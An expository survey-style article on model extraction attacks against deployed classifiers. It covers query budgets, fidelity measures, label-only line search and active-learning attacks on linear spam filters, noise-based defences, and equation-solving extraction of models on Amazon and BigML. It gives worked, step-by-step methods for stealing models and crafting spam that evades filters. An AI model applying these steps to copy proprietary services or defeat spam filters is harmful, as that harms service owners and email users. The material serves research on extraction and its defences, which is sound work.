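# How query budgets and decision-boundary queries affect model extraction attacks on deployed classifiers

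## What a model extraction attack is and how its success is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example marking an email as spam or legitimate. A model extraction attack, also known as model stealing, copies a classifier that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the classifier, records its answers and builds a second model from these input-answer pairs. The deployed classifier is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate.

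Model extraction attacks usually target prediction services. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host trained models in the cloud and typically charge by the query. Customers use these models through an interface that hides the architecture and the parameters, which are the numbers learned during training. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* that someone using a model inside a phone is in much the same position.

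The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the attacker's goal as extracting information about a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries. Most researchers go beyond this definition and copy a model's behaviour without trying to recover its parameters. NIST also counts attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions, but an attacker who can only submit queries has access only to the inputs and the model's answers.

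The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may send. Queries can cost money and raise suspicion, so attackers try to learn as much as possible from each one. They can learn more from an input near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, than from an input whose answer they could have predicted. A boundary query is one whose input the attacker picks because it is close to that boundary.

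### What the target model returns

Suppose an image classifier has four classes (cat, dog, fox, truck) and receives a picture of a cat. It first computes one raw number per class, called a logit: say 4.25, 3.00, 2.08 and 0.69. The softmax function then turns the logits z into confidence scores that add up to one:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the scores come to 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. How much of this the service passes on is the owner's choice. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels, from least to most revealing:

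- the label of the likeliest class ("cat"), known as a hard label
- that label with its score (cat, 0.70)
- the top-k scores, which for k = 2 are cat 0.70 and dog 0.20
- the full vector of scores
- the logits

Each level contains everything in the level above it. Logits also contain information that the scores lack. Adding 1 to all four logits leaves every score unchanged, so the logits' absolute values cannot be recovered from the scores.

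From a hard label, the attacker learns only that the target chose "cat". The full vector also shows, for example, that the target gave "dog" ten times the probability of "truck" for the same picture. According to *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting services that return scores, such similarities between classes make scores more useful than labels for training a surrogate. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared labels with scores got a better surrogate from the scores.

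Some services also explain their answers. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit these explanations, therefore find the common term "black-box" too coarse. It covers both services that return only labels and services that return the gradient, which is how the output responds to a small change in each input feature. If the target is linear, meaning its output is a weighted sum of the features, a single gradient query reveals all the weights.

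### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Write f for the target, g for the surrogate, and y for the true class of an input x. Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals, which their successors have largely adopted:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which g(x) = y.
- Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which g(x) = f(x), whether or not the shared answer is right.
- Functionally equivalent extraction requires g(x) = f(x) on every possible input.

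Ten invented emails are enough to pull the first two apart.

| Email | True class | Target | Surrogate | Surrogate correct | Agrees with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | spam | yes | yes |
| 2 | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | yes | yes |
| 3 | spam | legitimate | spam | yes | no |
| 4 | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | yes | yes |
| 5 | spam | spam | spam | yes | yes |
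| 6 | legitimate | legitimate | spam | no | no |
| 7 | spam | spam | spam | yes | yes |
| 8 | legitimate | spam | legitimate | yes | no |
| 9 | spam | spam | spam | yes | yes |
| 10 | legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | yes | yes |

The surrogate's accuracy is 90%, higher than the target's 80%, but its fidelity is only 70%. If its one error had been on email 3, which the target also misclassifies, its accuracy would still be 90%, but its fidelity would rise to 90%. The two models' accuracies therefore don't determine how often the models agree.

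The same gap appears in real attacks. In one run in *Attackers Can Do Better*, the target was a small image network with 91.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The surrogate, a larger network trained on 45,000 pictures labelled by the target, reached 96.29% accuracy and 91.95% fidelity. It reproduced only about a fifth of the target's errors. Part of its accuracy must come from ImageNet, a much larger picture collection it had been trained on before the attack.

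Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the surrogate's fidelity, since errors are harder to copy than correct answers. But in this run, their figures show fidelity slightly above the target's accuracy, which suggests a strong tendency rather than a strict limit.

The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a free replacement for a paid service needs accuracy, and it is a bonus if the surrogate corrects the target's errors. An attacker who wants a model to study before attacking the original needs fidelity, which means the surrogate must reproduce the target's errors too. This attacker may search for small changes to inputs that fool the surrogate, then try them on the target. The share of these changes that transfer, meaning they also fool the target, is another measure of success.

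Other attackers want the exact parameters, for instance to inspect what a network represents internally. The right measure of their success is the difference between the recovered and the true values, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) explain in their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. But different parameters can produce the same outputs. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights going into such a unit, along with its bias (a constant it adds), and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units. An attacker can therefore use queries to identify a family of interchangeable networks, but not which member the owner has. Recovering any member achieves functional equivalence.

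No test set can establish functional equivalence, because the two models must agree on every input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that even given both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known for all cases. NIST's guide uses the term more loosely, for a model with similar performance on the task, which is closer to accuracy. It also applies the NP-hardness result to extraction rather than to comparing the two models.

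Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates with the target's own data and settings, varying only the random elements of training. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures of clothing, 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% on random inputs. A surrogate can thus match the target on the inputs customers usually send but disagree with it much more often on others. Ordinary test data may also never reach some branches of a decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no conditions. To test claims that an attack has recovered the full function, Oksuz and colleagues therefore prefer inputs spread evenly over the input space.

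### What the attacker has to send

The 2023 survey sorts query data into four kinds. For a target that recognises faces they would be:

- original data: the photographs that trained the target
- problem-domain data: other photographs of faces
- non-problem-domain data: photographs of anything else
- artificial data: generated images or plain noise

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a study of how researchers design and evaluate these attacks, includes unseen pictures from the same source in its definition of original data. Machine-learning papers often call all such inputs in-distribution data. In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real inputs and must generate every query. However, the program that generates the pictures may have learned from millions of real ones, so the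 attack may still use knowledge of real pictures.

*Attackers Can Do Better* shows how much the choice of pictures matters by varying them while keeping the target and the surrogate's architecture the same. The target returned only labels. With 1,000 queries, fidelity was 81% for original pictures, 69% for other pictures of the same ten classes and 66% for generated ones. With 45,000 queries, it was 92%, 88% and 79%. Fidelity was therefore higher with 1,000 original pictures than with 45,000 generated ones, and the same was true of the two other targets in the study. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) likewise finds that the attacker's prior knowledge of the data is the main factor in both the success and the cost of an attack.

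### Ways of stating a budget

The simplest way to state a query budget is as the total number of queries, which is also what a service can limit or bill. To compare attacks on targets of different sizes, researchers divide this total by the number of parameters in the target or by the number of examples it was trained on.

The two ratios can make the same budget look very different in size. For a target with 21 million parameters and 50,000 training pictures, roughly the scale of a common network trained on CIFAR-10, a budget of 45,000 queries is 0.002 per parameter and 0.9 per training picture. A budget of 20 million, which some data-free attacks use, is about one per parameter and 400 per training picture.

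Counting queries per parameter makes most sense for exact recovery, where each parameter is an unknown to solve for. Attacks that solve equations for the parameters need one to four queries per parameter, according to the 2023 survey. Attacks that train a surrogate on labelled examples don't solve such equations, so it is more natural to compare their query counts with the size of the target's training set. In the 2025 evaluation study, most attacks on image classifiers use between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks with millions of queries use at least 100.

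Even an absolute query count needs a rule for which queries to include. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), which studies attacks on networks whose units communicate in pulses, gives a clear one. The attacker gets 102,400 queries and sees only labels. Repeated inputs count toward this budget, but the queries the researchers use to evaluate the finished surrogate do not. An attack that repeats its queries therefore gets labels for at most 20,480 different inputs. Counting is also ambiguous when a service returns explanations, because it may run its model many times to produce one. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count the attacker's requests or the model's runs.

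Oliynyk and colleagues reserve "query budget" for an outside limit on queries, such as a cap, a price or a monitor that cuts off suspicious customers, and "number of queries" for how many the attack needs to work. Papers often confuse the two. They cite a survey of practitioners in which some deployed models allowed fewer than 100 queries, although unlimited access was also common.

More queries do not always produce a better copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, an attack using generated images on one of the targets reached 72% fidelity at 5,000 queries, 69% at 20,000 and 74% at 45,000. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where two of four attacks produced less capable copies as the budget grew.

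### Why a query count cannot stand alone

An attack that extracts a model with 10,000 queries could be strong or weak, depending on what the attacker sent, what the classifier returned and what counted as success. Even "fidelity" can refer to different measures of success. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), for example, fixes the budget at 500 queries and measures fidelity by R², a statistic for how closely two sets of numerical outputs match, which cannot be converted into a share of matching labels.

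The 2025 evaluation study shows how far this undermines comparison. It examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them into 24 settings by the attacker's knowledge: four kinds of data, three kinds of output (labels, scores, or explanations and gradients), and whether the surrogate shares the target's architecture. No setting held more than 11 papers, and a quarter held none. The number of comparable papers may be even smaller, because the scheme leaves out whether the surrogate was trained on other data before the attack, and most of the papers did not report this.

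Transfer is even harder to compare across papers, because larger alterations fool models more easily. The maximum alteration size ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers that reported it.

Because of these gaps, the study recommends that researchers state the attacker's data, the target's outputs, what the attacker knows of the architecture, any earlier training of the models, and the query budget before running anything. If the attacker uses the target to label a validation set (the examples for checking progress during training), those queries should ideally count towards the budget. Researchers should report both accuracy and fidelity alongside the target's own accuracy, and compare their results with earlier attacks that make the same assumptions. The study also recommends testing against real services and current defences, and publishing code and negative results.

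Oksuz and colleagues also ask for a curve of fidelity against the number of queries, instead of a single final score. This would make the effect of a query budget much easier to see. Two attacks with equal fidelity at 50,000 queries may differ widely at 1,000, and an attacker limited to 1,000 queries cares only about fidelity up to that point.

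## A linear spam filter that returns only labels

A linear spam filter describes each email by a list of numbers, its features, and gives each feature a weight. If the weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, the email counts as spam. With features x, weights w and threshold T, the rule is

spam if w · x > T, where w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The decision boundary consists of the inputs with w · x = T. It is a point for one feature, a line for two and a flat surface for more. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how a spammer who sees only hard labels can exploit such a filter.

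### What the spammer has and wants

Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of feature values, and learns only whether the filter labels the result as spam. Lowd and Meek admit that this setup is idealised. A real spammer may have to guess the features, and may be unable to write an email for every combination of values.

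Starting with one email from each class can save the attacker many queries. If the rarer class makes up a share p of all inputs, an attacker who samples at random needs about 1/p queries to find its first member, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma point out in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025). An attacker who can send extreme inputs may find one sooner, but even slight noise in the labels can remove this advantage. Spammers don't need to search this way because they can easily get examples of both classes.

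The spammer also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best if it got through. Every change to it has a price. If the ideal message has features xᵃ, and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit, a message x costs

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The attack succeeds if it finds a message that passes the filter at the lowest possible cost, or within a fixed factor of it. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Finding such a message can be much easier than copying the filter. In the extreme case where every message sells equally well, the spammer needs no queries because one of the starting emails already passes.

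### Finding the weights by line search

Suppose first that features can take any real value. An invented filter with three features blocks an email when 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃ > 3, a rule the attacker cannot see. The blocked email is (4, 2, 1), with a weighted sum of 8, and the passing email is (1, 0, 2), with a weighted sum of 0.

1. Find a feature that matters. The attacker turns the blocked email into the passing one, one feature at a time, and queries after each change. Here the first change, x₁ from 4 to 1, already flips the label. So x₁ has a non-zero weight, and the weight is positive because the higher value gave spam. This step takes at most one query per feature.
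2. Find a boundary point. The attacker bisects between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 4. The filter blocks 2.5 and 1.75 but passes 1.375, and the search closes in on 1.5. Twelve queries locate the boundary to within 0.001.
3. Fix the scale. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker may set the weight of x₁ to 1. Lowering x₁ by one more unit, to 0.5, then gives an email exactly one unit below the threshold.
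4. Measure the other features. From this email, the attacker moves one feature at a time until the label flips, first in doubling steps and then by bisection. Feature x₂ must rise by 4 to make up the missing unit, so its weight is 1/4. Feature x₃ must fall by 2, so its weight is −1/2.

The recovered weights are 1, 1/4 and −1/2, with a threshold of 1.5. These are the hidden values divided by two, so they describe the same filter. The attacker has found three points on the boundary, one along each feature, and these determine the plane.

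The search in step 4 would never end for a feature with zero weight, so the attacker first tries a very large change in each direction and records the weight as zero if the label stays the same. The number of queries each search needs to find a weight to within a factor of 1 + ε grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the two weights.

The spammer can now find the lowest-cost message that gets through. The filter's sum for the ideal spam (4, 2, 1) is 5 above the threshold, and the spammer can remove that excess by lowering x₁ by 2.5, raising x₃ by 5 or lowering x₂ by 10. If every feature has the same cost per unit, changing x₁ is best, but if a unit of x₁ costs three times as much as a unit of x₃, changing x₃ costs less than changing x₁. Because both the cost and the filter's sum are linear, no combination of changes costs less than the best single change. The spammer therefore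 picks the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to cost per unit and runs one last line search along it.

### Whole words and the Hotmail experiment

Many real filters check only whether a word is present, with no values in between. This rules out bisection and makes the filter much harder to recover. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-hard.

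When every added or disguised word counts equally, the spammer can still find a message that passes the filter with few changes from the ideal spam. The spammer starts from the email that passes and lists its differences from the ideal spam. The spammer then tries to shorten the list by dropping an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with one new change, using one query per trial to check whether the message still passes. When neither move works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change would outweigh the two least helpful ones in the current message combined, and the spammer would have found that swap.

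Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this search on two common kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could change only words from one of three lists, which contained 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most frequent words and 1,000 random words. They ran 1,000 attacks on each filter with each list.

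| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, frequent | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, frequent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
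| Maximum entropy, random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst disguised message changed 50% more words than the minimum, within the proven limit of 100%. Cutting the dictionary to 1,000 words reduced the number of queries by about 90% but required changing a few more words. However, each query represents an email sent to a test account, and 10,000 emails is a lot of traffic for disguising one message.

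The table also leaves out failed runs. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of starting emails would usually fix this.

They designed their methods to be easy to analyse, and they say that a spammer who knows the domain could manage with far fewer queries. The theoretical minimum for a label-only attack depends on how much information each label gives, and it is easiest to calculate for a filter with one feature.

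### One feature and one threshold

Let the single feature lie between 0 and 1, with the filter blocking everything above an unknown threshold θ. The attacker first queries 0.5. If the filter blocks it, θ lies below 0.5, and the next query is 0.25; otherwise the next query is 0.75. Every answer halves the interval that can contain θ. After 10 queries, the interval is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001.

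If the attacker sends random inputs, only the nearest one on each side of θ helps locate θ. After m queries, each of these two inputs is about 1/m from θ on average, so the interval between them is about 2/m wide. Shrinking it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) states that, in general, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε random labels to reach precision ε, but only on the order of log(1/ε) chosen ones.

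The random attacker wastes most of the budget on questions with known answers. Once the interval is 0.01 wide, 99 of every 100 random inputs fall outside it, and the attacker could have filled in their labels without asking. Entropy puts a number on this waste. If the attacker believes that the answer will be "spam" with probability p, the expected information in the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

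A query's label gives the attacker an average of 1 bit of information when both labels are equally likely, which is the most any yes-or-no answer can carry. When the odds are 99 to 1, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, so the attacker would need at least twelve such answers to learn as much. A label the attacker can already predict with certainty gives no information. Locating θ among 1,000 equally likely intervals takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so no label-only strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 10 queries. Bisection guarantees it in 10.

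### Whose uncertainty counts

The probability p in this formula is the attacker's belief about the answer, not the confidence score that the target computes internally, and the two can differ widely.

Suppose θ is 0.93. The attacker's first query, 0.5, is far from the boundary, and the target may score the email as almost certainly legitimate. The attacker still gains a full bit, because both labels were equally likely to the attacker before the answer. Later, the attacker knows that θ lies between 0.929 and 0.931. An email at 0.928 is very close to the boundary, and the target's score may be near 50%, but querying it gives the attacker no information because the attacker can already work out the label.

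The two kinds of uncertainty coincide late in an attack, once every filter that fits the answers so far has a boundary close to the target's. The inputs on which these filters disagree then also lie near the target's boundary. Early on, the attacker can only guess where the boundary is and query near that guess.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) turns this into a rule for active learning, the practice of choosing which inputs to label by how much their labels are expected to teach. The best next input is the one whose label y gives the most information about the unknown parameters θ. Given the past answers D, that is

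information = H[y | x, D] − average over plausible θ of H[y | x, θ]

The first term is the attacker's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain if the attacker knew the parameters, because the target's answers can be random. For a filter that always gives the same answer to the same query, the second term is zero, so the attacker should query where the plausible filters are split most evenly between the two labels.

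With several features, an input can lie right next to the boundary and still be a wasted query. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, give an exact test for this. Past answers already settle that an input x is legitimate if non-negative numbers uᵢ and vⱼ exist with

x = Σᵢ uᵢ · (legitimate input i) − Σⱼ vⱼ · (spam input j), and Σᵢ uᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ = 1

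If all the vⱼ are zero, x lies between known legitimate inputs. Otherwise, x may, for example, lie beyond a legitimate email on a straight line that starts at a spam email. A straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once, so every input on that line beyond the legitimate email must also be legitimate. The same test with the classes swapped finds the inputs already settled as spam. The test is a routine optimisation problem that an attacker can solve without querying the filter.

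### From one feature to many

Theorists call the inputs on one side of a flat boundary a halfspace. They often assume that the boundary passes through the origin, since a threshold can be written as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The labels then depend only on the direction of the weight vector, so the true vector w* and the recovered vector w can both be scaled to length one. The error ε is the distance ‖w* − w‖ between them. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the two filters disagree on about ε/π of them, so ε = 0.001 means a fidelity of about 99.97%.

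A counting argument shows how many queries any label-only attack needs. With d features, the possible weight vectors form the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The vectors within ε of a given one cover a patch, and the patch's share of the surface shrinks at least as fast as ε^(d−1). An attacker who must end up within ε of the truth, wherever it lies, therefore needs at least (1/ε)^(d−1) different possible results. But m yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^m results. Hence

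m ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε)

This is about log₂(1/ε) queries per feature, the same price as bisecting a single threshold.

To approach this limit, the attacker would track all the weight vectors that fit the answers so far and each time send an input that splits them in half. Finding such an input is very hard in many dimensions, and for neural networks it is harder still to analyse how a query affects the set of candidates. But the split doesn't have to be exact. In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) let a small committee of classifiers pick the queries and show that the error falls exponentially with the number of queries as long as the information per query stays above some positive bound.

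In *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015) approximate the set of remaining candidates by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. They then send an input that lies on the boundary of the current best guess and cuts the ellipsoid across its longest axis, the direction the attacker knows least about. In their simulations, with d between 25 and 75 features, the error after m queries was about exp(−m/2d), so reaching an error of ε takes about 2d ln(1/ε) queries.

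Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' comparison with uncertainty sampling shows that querying close to the boundary is not enough to keep the number of queries low. Uncertainty sampling also queries inputs on the boundary of the current guess, but it picks them at random. It can keep narrowing the ellipsoid in directions where it is already narrow and leave it long in another. With 25 features and an error of 0.0001, their method needed less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty sampling. By their formula, it needed about 460, which would put uncertainty sampling above 15,000. Their runs stopped at 1,000 queries, so the 3% figure must be an extrapolation, but the gap is large in any case.

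Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, avoid the ellipsoid with a method called dimension coupling, which reduces the problem to a series of bisections. The attacker starts with two features and ignores the rest. The part of w* that involves only these two is a vector in a plane, so its direction is an angle, which the attacker can find by bisection. The attacker then treats this direction as a single new feature, pairs it with another feature and bisects again. After d − 1 bisections, the one remaining direction is the estimate of w*. The method needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, and in noise-free tests it ran about a thousand times faster than competing methods.

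All these methods require the attacker to be able to invent inputs. Wang and Dughmi show how many more queries an attacker may need when limited to a fixed pool of real ones. If n inputs lie along a curve so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, an attacker limited to those inputs may have to try nearly all of them to find the one the target singles out. An attacker who can also query points off the curve can narrow down the line's position, much as in bisection. So with only two features, an attacker limited to the pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, while one who can invent inputs needs only on the order of log(1/ε).

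How much an attacker loses by choosing queries from a pool instead of inventing them depends on where the boundary lies. If the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs are well spread, a large pool is nearly as good as free choice. For boundaries elsewhere, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a pool brings little benefit over labels for randomly chosen inputs unless its size grows exponentially with a power of the number of features. A spammer who can submit only natural emails is therefore in a much weaker position than the theory of invented queries implies.

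### Extracting halfspaces in practice

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) explicitly links these algorithms to model extraction. In its definition, the attacker knows what kind of model the target is, sends at most q queries and outputs a surrogate. The attack is an ε-extraction with confidence γ if the surrogate's error is at most ε with probability at least γ, for every target of that kind. The error measure depends on the setting. For halfspaces, it is the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the weight vectors of the target and the surrogate. Any active learning algorithm that constructs its own queries is therefore also an extraction attack, with the same query count and the same guarantee.

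The ellipsoid method was tested on linear classifiers trained on standard data sets. On a set of handwritten digits with 64 features, it reduced the error to 0.0001 with 900 label queries, about 60 more than the minimum given by the counting argument. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the attack would have cost nine cents.

Lowd and Meek's line search did much worse in the same study. The last column of the table below is calculated from the ratios Chandrasekaran and colleagues report between the two methods' query counts.

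| Data set | Line search: queries | Line search: error reached | Dimension coupling: queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | about 110 |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | about 290 |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | about 720 |

An error of 0.665 means the recovered weights point almost 40 degrees away from the true weights, so the copy is poor. The comparison is a little unfair to line search, which is designed to achieve a small relative error in each weight. It uses queries to measure tiny weights that hardly affect the direction of the whole vector, and it needs more queries as the smallest weight shrinks.

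In the experiments, the attacks also stopped when the error fell below the goal, which a real attacker could not check without knowing the true weights. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead stopped once the surrogate had barely changed over the last few rounds, they found similar errors and query counts. They warn that a small distance between weight vectors does not always mean good predictions on real data.

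### When some labels are wrong

The attacks so far assume that the target returns the label it computed. An owner might flip some labels at random to mislead attackers, and bisection handles these errors badly. After one flipped label, the attacker discards the half that contains the true boundary and never searches it again. The ellipsoid method has the same weakness, and Chen and colleagues found that it fails even when only a few labels are wrong.

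If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, whatever the input, it carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, which is 0.53 bits when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.03 bits when 40% are. The attacker should therefore expect to need at least about twice as many queries at the 10% error rate and about 34 times as many at 40%.

The simplest remedy is to send every input several times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this defeats any random flipping with ρ below one half. An attack that needs q queries without noise then needs at most

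8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ is the failure probability of the original attack, and the new attack fails with probability at most 2δ. The guarantee is expensive. For 900 queries, 40% wrong answers and a 90% chance of success, it comes to about 1.8 million.

Chen and colleagues do better by keeping every direction under consideration when answers may be wrong. In each two-feature problem, the attacker assigns a probability to every direction on the circle and sends the input that splits the total probability in half. If a fraction ρ of answers are wrong, the attacker then multiplies the probability of the directions that agree with the answer by 2(1 − ρ), and that of the others by 2ρ. With 10% wrong answers, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2, so later answers can correct the effect of a false one. With no wrong answers, the factors are 2 and 0, which is ordinary bisection. In tests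 with 1,000 features, the errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller than those from majority voting with the same number of queries.

The flip probability may also vary from input to input. Yan and Zhang's *Revisiting Perceptron* gives an algorithm that needs about d/(1 − 2η)² · ln(1/ε) labels if each label flips with probability at most η. For η = 0.4, that is 25 times as many labels as without noise.

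In the digits experiment, dimension coupling with 40% wrong answers took 36,546 queries to reach an error of 0.0001. That is about 40 times the 900 queries of the noise-free attack, close to the factor of 34 from the entropy formula, although the two attacks used different algorithms. The attacker's cost rises from $0.09 to $3.65, which is still low, and the owner would have to give honest customers wrong answers 40% of the time to impose it.

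Randomness that depends on the input is a stronger defence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a service that draws a slightly different weight vector for each query. Far from the boundary, all these vectors give the same label, so customers notice little. Near the boundary, the label is almost random. The ellipsoid method and dimension coupling both send most of their queries there, and both attacks failed. The attacker is still just as uncertain about each answer there, but the uncertainty now comes from the service's randomness. The two terms in the formula for information therefore almost cancel, and these answers reveal little about the weights.

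This defence does not prevent extraction, but an attacker who gives up boundary queries needs more queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues send random inputs in all directions, give each a plus or minus sign according to its label, and add them up. The signed inputs tend to point along w*, and their sideways parts cancel out, so the sum points roughly that way too. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. With a smaller constant than the cautious one in their proof, an error of 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries and an error of 0.001 took about 10 million, or $1,000 at Amazon's price.

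### The price of a filter with 100 features

For a filter with 100 features, an error of 0.001 and truthful labels, the results above give the following query counts.

| Approach | Formula | Label queries |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from the counting argument | (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) | about 990 |
| Ellipsoid method, at its measured rate | 2d ln(1/ε) | about 1,380 |
| Dimension coupling, with its proven guarantee | (d − 1) log₂(5π(d − 1)/ε), rounded up per bisection | about 2,080 |
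| Random inputs | d/ε, up to constants | 100,000 or more |

Dimension coupling needs twice the minimum number of queries because its proof allows for the errors of the 99 bisections adding up. Each bisection must therefore be about 500 times more precise than the final result, which takes 21 queries instead of about 10. A reasonable rule of thumb is thus ten label queries per feature, or 1,000 in total, up to a small constant factor. If the service returned confidence scores, the attacker could treat each score as an equation and solve for all the weights with about 101 queries.

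## Prediction services at Amazon and BigML, with and without confidence scores

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) carried out this kind of attack on Amazon and on BigML, a smaller company that sells machine-learning tools online. Both services returned confidence scores along with labels. The researchers then repeated most of their attacks without the scores, which was the first direct test of how much hiding them protects a service.

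The researchers trained the target models in their own accounts, so they put no customer's model at risk. They measured fidelity on test data and on inputs sampled uniformly from the whole input space.

### One equation per score

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also returns a score. It adds a constant β to the weighted sum of the features and passes the result through the sigmoid function:

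p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + β))

The score p exceeds 0.5 exactly when w · x + β is positive, so the decision boundary is flat, as in the spam filter. The attacker can undo the sigmoid:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β

The attacker can calculate the left side, the logit, from the score. The right side is linear in d unknown weights and one unknown constant. So d + 1 queries give d + 1 linear equations, which have a single solution as long as no equation follows from the others. Random inputs almost always satisfy this condition.

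Take the invented spam filter again, which blocks an email when 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃ > 3, and suppose it now returns a logistic score. Four queries are enough:

| Input | Score returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0759 | −2.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 |

The first logit is the constant, and subtracting it from the others gives the weights 2, 0.5 and −1. The scores reveal the absolute size of the weights, while line search needed dozens of labels for the same filter and found the weights only up to a common factor.

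Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions for every two-class data set in their collection. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each surrogate gave the same label as its target on every tested input, and their scores differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 113-query attack would have cost about six cents.

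Boundary queries have no advantage here. With exact scores, any d + 1 independent inputs work equally well, and the attacker can send them all in one batch. The attacker needs only d + 1 answers even if the owner paid to train on millions of records. Any customer who plans to make more queries than that would save money by extracting the model first.

### More classes and a hidden layer

A softmax model with c classes computes each class's logit from a separate weight vector and constant, so it has c(d + 1) unknowns. A related design, one-vs-rest, trains a separate logistic regression for each class and rescales their scores to add up to one.

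Each answer now contains c scores, but the equations are no longer linear in the unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues therefore started from a guess and adjusted the surrogate's parameters until its scores matched the recorded ones. For both designs, this search has a single best solution. They also attacked a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, for which the search can stop at a solution that fits the answers only approximately.

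All three targets in the table below predict a person's race, in five categories, from 105 features of US census records.

| Target | Unknowns | Queries | Fidelity, test data | Fidelity, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
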